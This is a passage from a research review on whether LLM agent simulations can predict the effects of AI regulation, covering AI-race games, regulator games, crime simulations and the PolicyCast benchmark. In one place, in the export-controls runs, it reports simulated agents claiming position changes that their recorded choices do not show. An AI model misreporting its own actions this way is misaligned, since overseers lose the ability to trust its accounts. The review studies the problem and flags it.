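Researchers can also leave the simulation as it is, measure its errors on a sample of real people and subtract them. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose an agency applies a new inspection rule to 2,000 randomly chosen businesses but can afford to check compliance at only 500 of them. The simulation predicts that 60% of those 500 comply, but the agency finds that 48% do, so the prediction is 12 points too high. The simulation predicts 62% compliance for the 1,500 unchecked businesses, and the agency subtracts 12 points to get 50%. The agency does the same for businesses under the old rule, and the difference between the two corrected figures is the estimated effect of the new rule.

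A bad simulation does little harm here, because the method gives its predictions less weight when they are uninformative. A good one helps by making the estimate more precise. Batistoni and colleagues found that in Sweden the predictions were worth as much as multiplying the number of measured participants by

1 / (1 − 0.75 × ρ²)

where 0.75 is the share of people whose outcomes the method treats as unknown. The correlation ρ measures how well the predictions track individual outcomes, beyond what the analysis already takes into account. If ρ is 0.4, the measured sample is worth 14% more. To double its worth, ρ would have to be about 0.82.

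The largest gain they achieved in Sweden was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the 1,657. A regression on four survey questions about vaccines did nearly as well. In Ghana, they detected no gain, whereas spreading the same number of measured participants over more villages would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

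Nobody can measure behaviour under a law that is not yet in force, so half of the data needed for the correction is missing. Data on present behaviour can correct a simulation's starting level, but not its estimate of the law's effect. In the example of the reminder letters, adding 3 points to both of Simulation A's figures corrects its starting level but leaves its estimated effect at 10 points, when the true effect is 4. Correcting only Simulation B's starting level, from 30% to 50%, would change its accurate estimate of +4 points to −16.

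A government can sometimes collect partial evidence before adopting a policy by running a pilot, studying a similar law abroad, surveying compliance officers, or watching people play rival AI developers in a game. But firms may treat a one-year pilot as temporary, and in Lucas's example of the investment tax credit, that expectation changed the size of the response severalfold. A pilot among a few firms also doesn't show what happens when all their competitors face the same rule. Surveys record what people say they would do, and Li and Ji's results suggest that language models already predict attitudes better than actions. There are also too few leading AI developers to provide a sample of 500.

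### A test of realism as a guide

Researchers could test whether Li and Ji's result still holds by repeating their comparison with current models and a wider range of behaviour. They would build perhaps 30 versions of a simulation from different models and prompts, and score each on how well it reproduces the behaviour of people who received no intervention. They would then publish each version's predictions for several dozen interventions before testing those interventions on people. If the most realistic versions also predicted the effects best, developers could use realism to choose between simulations when no experiment is available. Otherwise, realism would not be a reason to put more trust in a simulation's predictions about policy.

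Each version should also have to beat a forecast of no effect and a direct forecast by the same language model. The first comparison matters because a forecast of no effect would have passed all four of Shao and colleagues' tests of whether simulated and human changes in people's intentions were equivalent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three. The human samples also have to be large. Shao and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs more than about 540 people in each condition to show that even a perfect simulation matches the human change to within 0.1 standard deviations.

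The outcomes should be recorded actions, such as what randomly chosen taxpayers declare after the tax authority sends them a letter saying they are more likely to be audited. Such a letter changes what people expect the authority to do, as a new policy rule would. The climate messages in Li and Ji's study instead tried to change people's minds about a problem.

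## Can agents stand in for AI companies, regulators and users?

Most of the experiments described so far compared language models with shoppers, students, survey respondents and households, whom researchers can recruit by the thousand. An AI law applies mainly to a handful of companies and the agency that supervises them. The earlier evidence is therefore most relevant to simulating users, and much less relevant to simulating the companies and regulators whose decisions matter most.

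### Why companies are harder to simulate than people

When a simulation covers thousands of households, its errors about individual households can partly cancel out. But if it covers six AI developers, the effect of a law may depend on what the largest one decides, and researchers have only six real decisions to compare with the simulated ones.

Those decisions are also hard to observe. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* that researchers rarely get access to top executives, and that the few who take part have strong reasons to present themselves well. A company also has more ways than a household to respond to being studied. It can employ people to look for gaps in a draft law, and if it knows that a regulator calibrates a simulation on the company's past conduct, it has a reason to make compliance look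 expensive.

The biggest difference between a company and a single agent is that a company consists of many people who disagree. After a new audit rule, the safety team may want to start testing at once while the product team wants to launch first, and the outcome depends partly on who reports to whom. Simulations usually leave out this internal disagreement. Dave and colleagues reduce each AI company to one "strategy team" prompt and a short profile. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which simulates corruption in government, has a single agent play a whole institution, such as the Treasury or Parliament, so its Parliament can't have a split vote.

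*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) represents some of this structure. Its chief executive agent divides a company's resources after hearing conflicting advice from four other executives, each with information the others lack. But the paper tests how well models make such decisions, while a policy simulation needs to reproduce how real companies make them, including their mistakes. Adding agents also creates more ways for a simulation to fail. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that language models were less reliable in roles that required interpreting other agents' signals than in roles where they responded directly to payoffs.

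Garzon-Vico and colleagues tried to simulate individual executives instead. They collected speeches, interviews and annual reports from 181 chief executives of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, and used software to score how much each executive's language stressed five moral concerns, such as harm and loyalty. In a trial with 25 of the executives, personas given these scores behaved more consistently with the scores than personas given only the executives' own words. This mainly shows that the model followed its prompt, which contained the scores.

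The researchers then asked all 181 personas whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, and compared their answers with those of 307 ordinary participants in an earlier study. The personas' judgements depended less on how much they cared about avoiding harm than the participants' did. Garzon-Vico and colleagues consider this a realistic "CEO flavor", but it could equally be an error by the model. If similarity to ordinary people counts as success and difference counts as realism about executives, no result could have shown that the personas were wrong.

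### An AI race played for money

The best human benchmark for simulated AI developers comes from Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired up people online and had each one run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. They also earn a small amount that depends on both choices:

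| Own choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with a probability of 20%, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies that tie get 50 each. But a company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned in the race, with probability

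setback risk = cap × unsafe rounds / all rounds

The cap is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and players know it from the start. A company that finishes behind keeps its small earnings and has no risk of a setback.

Here is one possible race that happens to end after five rounds:

| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns | A's position | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
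| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

A has earned 8.4 and wins the prize by half a step, which brings its total to 108.4. It played unsafe in three of the five rounds, so with a cap of 60% its setback risk is 60% × 3/5 = 36%. Its expected earnings are 0.64 × 108.4 = 69.4. B keeps its 6.6.

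If A had played safe in round 5, the companies would have tied. Each would have had 7 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. With a setback risk of 60% × 2/5 = 24%, each company's expected earnings would have been 0.76 × 57 = 43.3. A's last unsafe move therefore raised its own expected earnings by 26 and lowered B's by about 37.

The cap represents a policy tool. A regulator could create a similar incentive by investigating whichever company wins the market and confiscating its profits, with a probability that rises with the number of safety tests the company skipped. The next table shows how different caps would have affected A's choice in round 5.

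| Cap | A's expected earnings if unsafe in round 5 | A's expected earnings if safe in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101.9 | 54.7 |
| 60% | 69.4 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 49.9 | 36.5 |

Even the highest cap doesn't make the safe move more profitable in this position, because winning is worth so much more than a tie. Yet two companies that play safe in all five rounds can each expect 55, while two that always play unsafe can each expect 54, 24 or 6, depending on the cap.

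### How people and models responded to the risk

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was closest to people at 54%. Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

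For policy, the response to the cap matters more than these averages. The table shows the share of unsafe choices at each cap for people and the five language models with published rates. The theoretical prediction comes from a model in which companies tend to imitate the more successful of four simple strategies.

| Players | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% | Change from 10% to 90%, in points |
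|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
| Theory | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | −97.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |

A government that tested the lever on Gemini 3 Flash would conclude that it nearly halves unsafe development, while one that used GPT-5-nano would conclude that it has no effect. For an increase from 60% to 90%, the models' results ranged from an 18-point fall in unsafe development to a 7-point rise, whereas people's behavior hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest, and at those two caps it was far closer to the theory than to people.

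The effect in humans is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% caps, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the caps were no longer statistically significant. The model figures are also rough, because they come from only ten races per cap.

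The players were also recruited through a website for paid studies, with an average age of 28, rather than being executives. The prize of 100 was worth £2, and losing it didn't mean having to answer to a board or dismiss staff. Each player made decisions alone. Even if a model matched these players perfectly, it would still be an open question whether companies behave like them.

The experiment avoids one weakness of many policy simulations, because both people and models knew the rule and could expect their rivals to respond to it. But each player faced only one cap, so the results don't show how people who are used to one rule react when a regulator announces another.

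### Eleven ways to play

Pham and colleagues also compared whole sequences of moves. They described each player by its own choices, its rival's choices and the gap between them over the first five rounds, then used a program to group similar sequences without predefined categories. It found eleven patterns among 760 sequences and left 13% ungrouped.

People produced all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences matched none of the eleven, although its average was closest to the human average. The human sample had more chances to include every pattern, with 340 sequences against 60 for each model, but that can hardly explain why nearly all of a model's games look alike. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups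 of agents cooperated much as human groups do, although the individual agents did not behave like people.

Telling some agents to be cautious and others to be bold would make their behavior more varied, but the variety would come from a trait that barely predicted how people played the race. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised agents' unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Fernández Domingos and Han measured people's attitude to risk with a choice between gambles before the race, and it had almost no correlation with how often they played unsafe.

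People did respond to their rival. Their odds of playing unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. There was weaker evidence that falling behind made them less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance and can't prove from them that one move caused the next, but they suggest that policies should reduce the pressure to match an unsafe competitor, for instance through transparency or credible commitments to safety.

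Whether such policies do well in a simulation depends on the model used. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped to predict a player's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight among people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, which responded mainly to the gap between the companies. The cap mattered most for two of the Gemini models. Simulations with these two models would probably overestimate the effect of penalties and underestimate the effect of transparency.

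Many AI markets also have more than two competitors. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option 84% of the time in three-player races, compared with 54% early in two-player races. The payoffs and the prompt changed too, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. There is also no human experiment with three players to compare it with.

### Knowing the rules without keeping track of the game

A model can choose a sensible-looking move without identifying its position in the race. Pham and colleagues tested how often this happens by giving 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven players.

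| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

This model would have passed a test that checked only whether it understood the rules. The errors matter more in a race than in a single decision, because a mistaken move changes the situation both companies face when they make their next choice.

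The same model's choices also depended on how the researchers described the game. In a separate test at the game's three caps, it never played unsafe when the story was about technology, but played unsafe up to about a third of the time when the same game had a different story. Pham and colleagues also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story affected the model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did.

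The seven players are newer and would probably do much better on the questions, but Pham and colleagues did not give them the test. A policy simulation should include a test like this, with questions such as how many audits have taken place so far and what fine the company now expects. The program can also supply the results of calculations. When the researchers showed the small model a correct calculation, its accuracy rose from 52% to 76%.

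### A game between developers, regulators and users

Unlike the race, which has no regulator or customers, the game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) has three agents. A developer chooses whether to comply with safety rules, a regulator chooses whether to be strict or lenient, and a user chooses whether to trust the AI system and adopt it. The next table shows each agent's payoff if the user trusts the system, regulation is cheap and unsafe AI does slight harm.

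| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks the rules | Strict | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + reward |
| Breaks the rules | Lenient | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

Compliance costs the developer 0.5, and a strict regulator fines a developer that breaks the rules 1.5. The researchers varied the reward that a government pays the regulator for catching an offender. If the user doesn't trust the system, nobody gains anything, and a developer that complied or a regulator that was strict still bears the cost of that choice.

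If the reward is below 1, the regulator does better by being lenient, whatever the developer does. The developer then gains by breaking the rules, and users who foresee this stay away. A larger reward makes it worthwhile for the regulator to be strict, but only while some developers are breaking the rules.

Buscemi and colleagues also tried a version with conditional trust, in which users know the regulator's reputation and adopt the system only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator gets nothing, because nobody uses the system. This policy allows both a good and a bad outcome in which no party can gain by changing course alone. In the good outcome, users, developers and regulators all cooperate. In the bad one, users distrust the system, developers break the rules and regulators are lenient.

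The researchers ran the game once with three copies of GPT-4o and once with three copies of Mistral Large. Without conditional trust, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to trust, whereas the theory usually predicts that users will trust even though developers break the rules and regulators let them. Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. It made GPT-4o's agents more trusting and more compliant, even when the cost of regulation was so high that the theory predicts a collapse. Mistral's agents mostly cooperated without conditional trust but moved to the bad outcome with it, even when the cost of regulation was low.

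Conditional trust could mean that a law requires the regulator to publish its enforcement record. The simulations with one model imply that publication would build a safe market, while those with the other imply that it would destroy one. Both outcomes are consistent with the payoffs when regulation is cheap, so the payoffs don't determine which is more likely. The difference apparently comes from the models' own tendencies, and Buscemi and colleagues had no data on real users or regulators to show which tendency is realistic.

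Over ten rounds without conditional trust, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first but less over time, while cooperation among Mistral's agents fell and then recovered. Giving the agents personalities, such as a cautious developer or a strict regulator, made the two models' results more alike. This similarity makes a simulation easier to reproduce, but both models could still be wrong. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's distrust reflects public opinion in its training text, though they didn't test this. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

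Running every agent on the same model may affect the result. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had agents propose and vote on rules for AI disputes. Just after receiving a vote, agents in groups of five copies of one model returned it 45% of the time, compared with 16% in groups of ten different models. Some of this gap comes from group size, because agents are more likely to return a vote by chance when there are fewer candidates. But a simulated regulator and the companies it supervises might cooperate more easily because they are copies of the same model.

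### Simulated compliance and enforcement

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated law-breaking with official statistics. The researchers created 10,000 agents for each of four unnamed countries, with realistic distributions of age, income, education and other characteristics. Each agent faced a tempting situation, such as a chance to shoplift from a luxury shop or attack someone with a bottle in a bar, and chose from one illegal and two legal options.

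| | Official rate | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, country A | 1.35% | 1.16% | 1.03% |
| Assault, country A | 0.26% | 0.25% | 11.99% |
| Theft, country D | 0.04% | 0.28% | 2.41% |
| Assault, country D | 0.03% | 2.17% | 41.00% |

Qwen's results for country A are less impressive than they look, because the official figures are crimes per person in the population, while the simulated ones are the share of agents who commit a crime in one tempting situation. The two numbers need not match even if the simulation is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute the simulation's excess over official figures in poorer countries partly to unreported crime. That is plausible for theft, but it can hardly explain why two in five of Llama's agents would attack someone in a bar.

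Their test of enforcement is more useful here. They told Qwen's agents what usually happens to offenders, on a scale from nothing to extremely severe punishment. As expected, crime fell as the punishment became more serious. But it reached zero in all three scenarios once agents believed serious consequences were likely, which no real country has achieved. A regulator that relied on such agents would conclude that a credible threat ends all violations, and would employ too few inspectors. The scale also combines how likely a punishment is with how severe it is, so it can't show whether more audits would work better than larger fines.

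Wang and colleagues also simulated a company with three workers in an isolated town. The company agent had to maximise its profit and could cut wages or spend less on safety. The workers could negotiate, strike or sue. The same language model played the company and the workers, and wrote new laws in response to their lawsuits. Whenever a law closed one loophole, the company moved to a tactic that was still legal. To represent corruption, another version reversed 70% of the rulings and laws that favoured the workers, in the company's favour. The workers' lawsuits fell from an average of 7 to 3.7 per run, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3.

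This company adapts to new rules much more freely than the developers in the AI race, who have only two moves to choose from. But Wang and colleagues did not compare it with any real firm. They told it to maximise profit, gave it ways to exploit its workers, and had a language model decide what each action achieved. The simulation is therefore better for finding loopholes than for estimating how many companies would use them.

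Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms that decide whether to use AI tools and whether to insure against losses the tools might cause. With insurance available, 84% of firms used AI at the end of the simulation, compared with 75% without it, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt instead of 4.3. The researchers checked the firms' behaviour against economic theory and known patterns of technology adoption, but did not match the simulated firms to real ones. Some of the checks test only the program. For example, one confirms that firms consider three suppliers at a time, but the program never shows them more than three.

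The insurance simulation also holds moral hazard (the tendency to take less care once insured) constant. Taking less care is one of the main ways firms could respond to such a policy. If insured firms supervised their AI tools less closely, losses and premiums would rise, and the benefit could be much smaller than Yuan and colleagues report.

### Records that would allow a proper test

A proper test would give agents only the information each company had before a real rule change, then compare the decisions the agents predict with those the company made.

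| Data on each company | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Dated decisions before and after the change, such as safety spending, tests and delayed launches | Whether agents predict the response, as well as ordinary behaviour |
| Compliance costs, given to the regulator in confidence | Whether wrong predictions come from wrong costs or from wrong reasoning |
| Internal advice from safety, legal and product teams | Whether one agent per company is enough |
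| Decisions by similar companies that the rule did not cover | How much of the change the rule caused |

Outsiders can collect some of this already. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* cites a McKinsey study of how 1,600 firms moved investment between their divisions over a decade, so long records of company decisions exist. For AI laws, *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* provides dated policies with their official outcomes, but its evidence on who benefits and who suffers comes partly from expert analyses, which don't record what each company did. A regulator with the power to demand the costs and internal advice would probably have to supply them, and might have to run the test itself to keep them confidential.

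Public statements are a poor substitute for internal records. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) notes that the most faithful simulations of individuals relied on two-hour interviews, and that agents drift away from the person they represent when they have less background information. A company's public comments on a proposed law may be long enough to provide that background, but the company wrote them to influence the law.

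Pharmaceutical companies might be a good place to start, because drug regulation produces many dated decisions and Garzon-Vico and colleagues drew their executives from a directory of 116 companies, with public statements going back to 2000. Researchers could build agents from material that predates a change in drug regulation, then compare the agents' decisions with what each company did next. The change would have to come after the language model's training data end. An easier first step would be to repeat the AI race with managers from regulated companies, alone and in teams whose members have different information and goals. If the teams played much as the online participants did, the existing human benchmark would be more credible.

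A simulation that works for drug companies might still fail for AI developers, and there are too few AI developers to test this precisely. If a simulation predicted whether each of six companies would spend more or less on safety after a new law, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right by luck, assuming that the companies decide independently. If they copy one another, as people in the race seemed to do, six correct predictions may be little more evidence than one. Forecasts about named companies would therefore have to cover many different rules to provide much evidence.

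## Do simulations forecast the outcomes of real AI policies?

Testing a simulation on real AI policies requires records of many different rules, as well as predictions made without knowledge of the results. PolicyCast, which Linh Le and colleagues released in September 2026 with *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, partly provides both. It covers 1,260 bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies on AI, and 711 published analyses of them by law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others.

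### What the models had to predict

For each policy, a language model predicts whether it will pass, which kinds of organisation it will materially affect, and whether each kind will gain or lose. The model receives a short summary of the policy and, in some versions, a list of earlier events or a profile of each organisation. This evidence is supposed to date from before the decision, and the program deletes phrases such as "signed into law". Later evidence is used only to establish the correct answers.

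The score for gains and losses is called macro-F1. Suppose a set of policies affects 100 organisations, of which 64 gain and 36 lose. A model that always answers "gain" is right 64% of the time but tells nobody anything. F1 grades each answer separately:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "gain" answers that are correct, here 0.64. Recall is the share of real gains that the model predicted, here 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.78 for "gain". The model never answers "lose", so its F1 for that answer is zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.39, while a perfect model would get 1. PolicyCast's main test has the same 64–36 split, so a model must score above 0.39 there to do better than always answering "gain".

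### One analyst did better than many agents

In that test, Le and colleagues used 153 policies from 2024 or later and 34 kinds of organisation, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs. They compared a single prompt covering all the organisations with a separate agent for each one.

| Macro-F1 for gain or loss | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all organisations | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
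| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents that read the others' answers and revise | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The single prompt outperformed separate agents by 0.07 to 0.12. It was also better at identifying who is affected, although no method did this well, with F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.39. Le and colleagues think that a model judges each organisation better when it sees all of them together. But the single prompt also described a neutral analyst, while each agent had to reason only from its own interests. Some of the gap could therefore come from these roles rather than from dividing the work among agents.

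Either explanation would be a problem for policy simulations, because most of them consist of separate agents with separate interests. Longer character descriptions do not reliably help. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the researchers told each agent what its organisation does, wants and fears. Sixteen short examples of how earlier policies had affected organisations improved the score in eight of nine combinations of model and method.

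Further training improved scores more than using a larger model did. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, on policies from before 2024. In a test with 12 broad categories of organisation, its score for predicting gain or loss rose from 0.51 to 0.85, while the best larger model without this training scored 0.67. Its score for predicting who is affected rose from 0.10 to 0.62, while the larger models scored at most 0.43.

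These figures probably overstate how much the small model learned about policy. Software produced an unknown share of the labels in this test, and a model trained on similar labels can score well by learning patterns in how the software assigns labels. In a test on named companies and agencies, where a person had researched every case, training raised the score only from 0.61 to 0.69. That test is also harder in other ways, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

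Letting agents talk to each other did not consistently improve their forecasts. On 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B agents scored 0.73 before exchanging messages for 20 rounds. Messages to chosen recipients lowered the score by 0.09, and showing every agent all the answers lowered it by 0.04. A debate left the score unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4% of their answers. On a larger set of 151 policies, messages raised the share of correct answers by 3 to 6 percentage points but hardly changed macro-F1, because the agents shifted towards the more common answer.

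Real lobbyists often talk to pass on something the other side doesn't know, but these agents had all read the same summary. In a small pilot, Le and colleagues showed each agent only the clause that applied to it and asked for its reasons. Discussion then corrected three of 74 answers and made no correct answers wrong. Three corrections are too few to prove anything, but they suggest simulated talks are more likely to be useful when the agents have different information.

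### Will the bill pass?

To test predictions of whether bills would pass, Le and colleagues used 99 bills, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a method's accuracy on the bills that passed and its accuracy on those that failed. Random guessing scores 0.50 on average.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The bill's text | 0.80 |
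| Only whether it is a US federal bill | 0.86 |
| The bill's text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| A discussion among eight agents | 0.96 |

Le and colleagues found 558 AI bills in US congressional records since 2015, of which just 14 became law. Someone who knows only which bills are federal can therefore predict whether bills will become law better than a language model that has read them.

Adding earlier events raised the score to 0.89, and the whole improvement came from the 36% of bills for which PolicyCast lists such events. The events come from expert analyses, many published after the date of the bill. An analyst who knows that a bill passed will naturally mention the events that led up to it, so the selection of events may reveal the result even if they all happened before the vote.

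The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because the developers trained the models after 64% of the bills. This is data leakage, meaning that a model has seen, in training or in its prompt, the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose the agents remembered the results of those bills and scored 0.89 on the others. If leakage affected adopted and failed bills equally, their total score would be

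0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.89 = 0.96

Leakage alone could explain the entire advantage over 0.89, although this doesn't prove that the agents remembered anything. Le and colleagues say the passage scores are not a fully controlled forecasting test, partly because their records of which models and bills they used are incomplete.

### What moved the simulated negotiators

PolicyCast also lets agents propose joint actions to one another. To find out why agents accept, Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which an agent played by DeepSeek-V3 had accepted a proposal, returned the agent to the same situation and changed one part of its prompt. Another model, which had no access to what the agent had been shown, judged whether the agent now took the proposed action.

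| What the agent saw | Share that took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action listed as an option, without a pitch | 40.5% |

Adoption rose sixfold when the partner pitched the action, but the difference between pitching the action and merely listing it is within sampling error, so the partner's arguments had no detectable effect of their own. A reader of the original transcript would probably have concluded that the argument worked, because an agreement followed it.

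The wording of the instructions can matter even more. Le and colleagues simulated the US export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China. By default, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers prompted agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did, and 23 of those included both governments. An official who saw only the second run might think a deal between Washington and Beijing was possible, even though the researchers had in effect asked the agents for one.

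In separate runs on the same controls, the agents argued for ten rounds and none changed its recorded position. Qwen2.5-72B's agents still reported changing position 13 times, so a summary of the conversation would have described changes that never happened. In 12 of those 13 reports, the agents only repeated their support for expanding the controls.

A simulated coalition can include the right companies but be wrong about how they take part. For a 2024 US programme that gives researchers access to computing power, the agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. The real companies both contributed, Nvidia with $30 million and Microsoft with $20 million, but through separate commitments to the government.

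A simulated agreement is therefore not evidence that real parties would agree, or that a particular argument would persuade them. An experimenter making either claim should at least rerun the negotiation with the action listed but not argued for, and again without the proposal. The results should count recorded choices, not the agents' descriptions of them. Comparisons between rules need the same care. If companies can choose "set up a joint testing body" only in the runs with the new law, some will choose it because it is on the list, and their choice will look like an effect of the law. Simulated coalitions can still suggest possibilities for people to check.

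### Expert opinion as the answer key

PolicyCast's labels for gains and losses mostly record what people expected or judged, not what a policy caused. For the test with 34 kinds of organisation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the labels from the published analyses, so a high score means that a model's predictions match expert commentators' views as Claude extracted them. If most commentators expect a law to hurt start-ups but it helps them, the test still marks a prediction of harm as correct.

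People can apply these labels fairly consistently. Two annotators who could choose "gain", "loss", "neutral" or "uncertain" agreed on 72% of 90 cases, and on 39 of the 41 cases in which both chose gain or loss. But consistent labels can still be wrong about a policy's effects, and many of the policies have had no effects yet, since 792 of the 1,233 checked in an audit were still pending.

The labels also do not include effect sizes, so PolicyCast cannot test the accuracy of treatment effects, which Li and Ji found to be distinct from how realistic the answers are. It can test whether a method predicts the experts' view of who gains and loses, which could save an analyst some reading.

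Its models are also old: its version of GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and the larger open models from 2024. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison extrapolates from human forecasts collected in 2024. In a direct contest reported in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant.

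Today's systems would probably predict whether bills pass much better than PolicyCast's models did. Their record is weaker evidence of how well they predict the effects of laws, because forecasting questions need answers that everyone can look up later. Whether a bill passed meets that requirement, but how many accidents a law prevented does not.

### How answers leak into a back-test

In a back-test, researchers give a model the evidence available at some past date and ask it to predict an outcome they already know. This is much faster than waiting for new results, but it is hard to ensure that information about the outcome does not reach the model.

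Search engines are one source of leaks. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old pages, and others displayed recent headlines beside old articles. On questions with leaky pages, a language model had an average squared error of 0.242 when it read only clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With the leaky pages, the error fell to 0.108.

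Filtering search results reduces leaks of facts from after the cut-off date but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 filtered results and found such facts in 137 of them (1.37%). If these leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 50 results would encounter at least one about half the time, though not every leak would be relevant to its question.

The model's memory is harder to filter. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why even a faint memory matters. They assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome:

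forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a bill passed, which counts as 1, and a model with no memory of it would have given it a 40% chance. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory pulls the forecast halfway towards the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09.

Researchers often test for memorisation by checking whether a model does better on events from before the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came after the models' cut-off dates and so could not have been memorised. The check still wrongly flagged four of the five. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cut-off, so their forecasts are worse for events further from it. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cut-off,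 or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier.

The official cut-off dates may not be reliable either. GPT-3.5's training data supposedly end in September 2021, but when Le and colleagues asked it six questions about events from 2023 onwards, four of its answers contained a term specific to the real outcome. Some of these may have been good guesses. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) advise leaving a few months after the stated date, or using the model's release date instead, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

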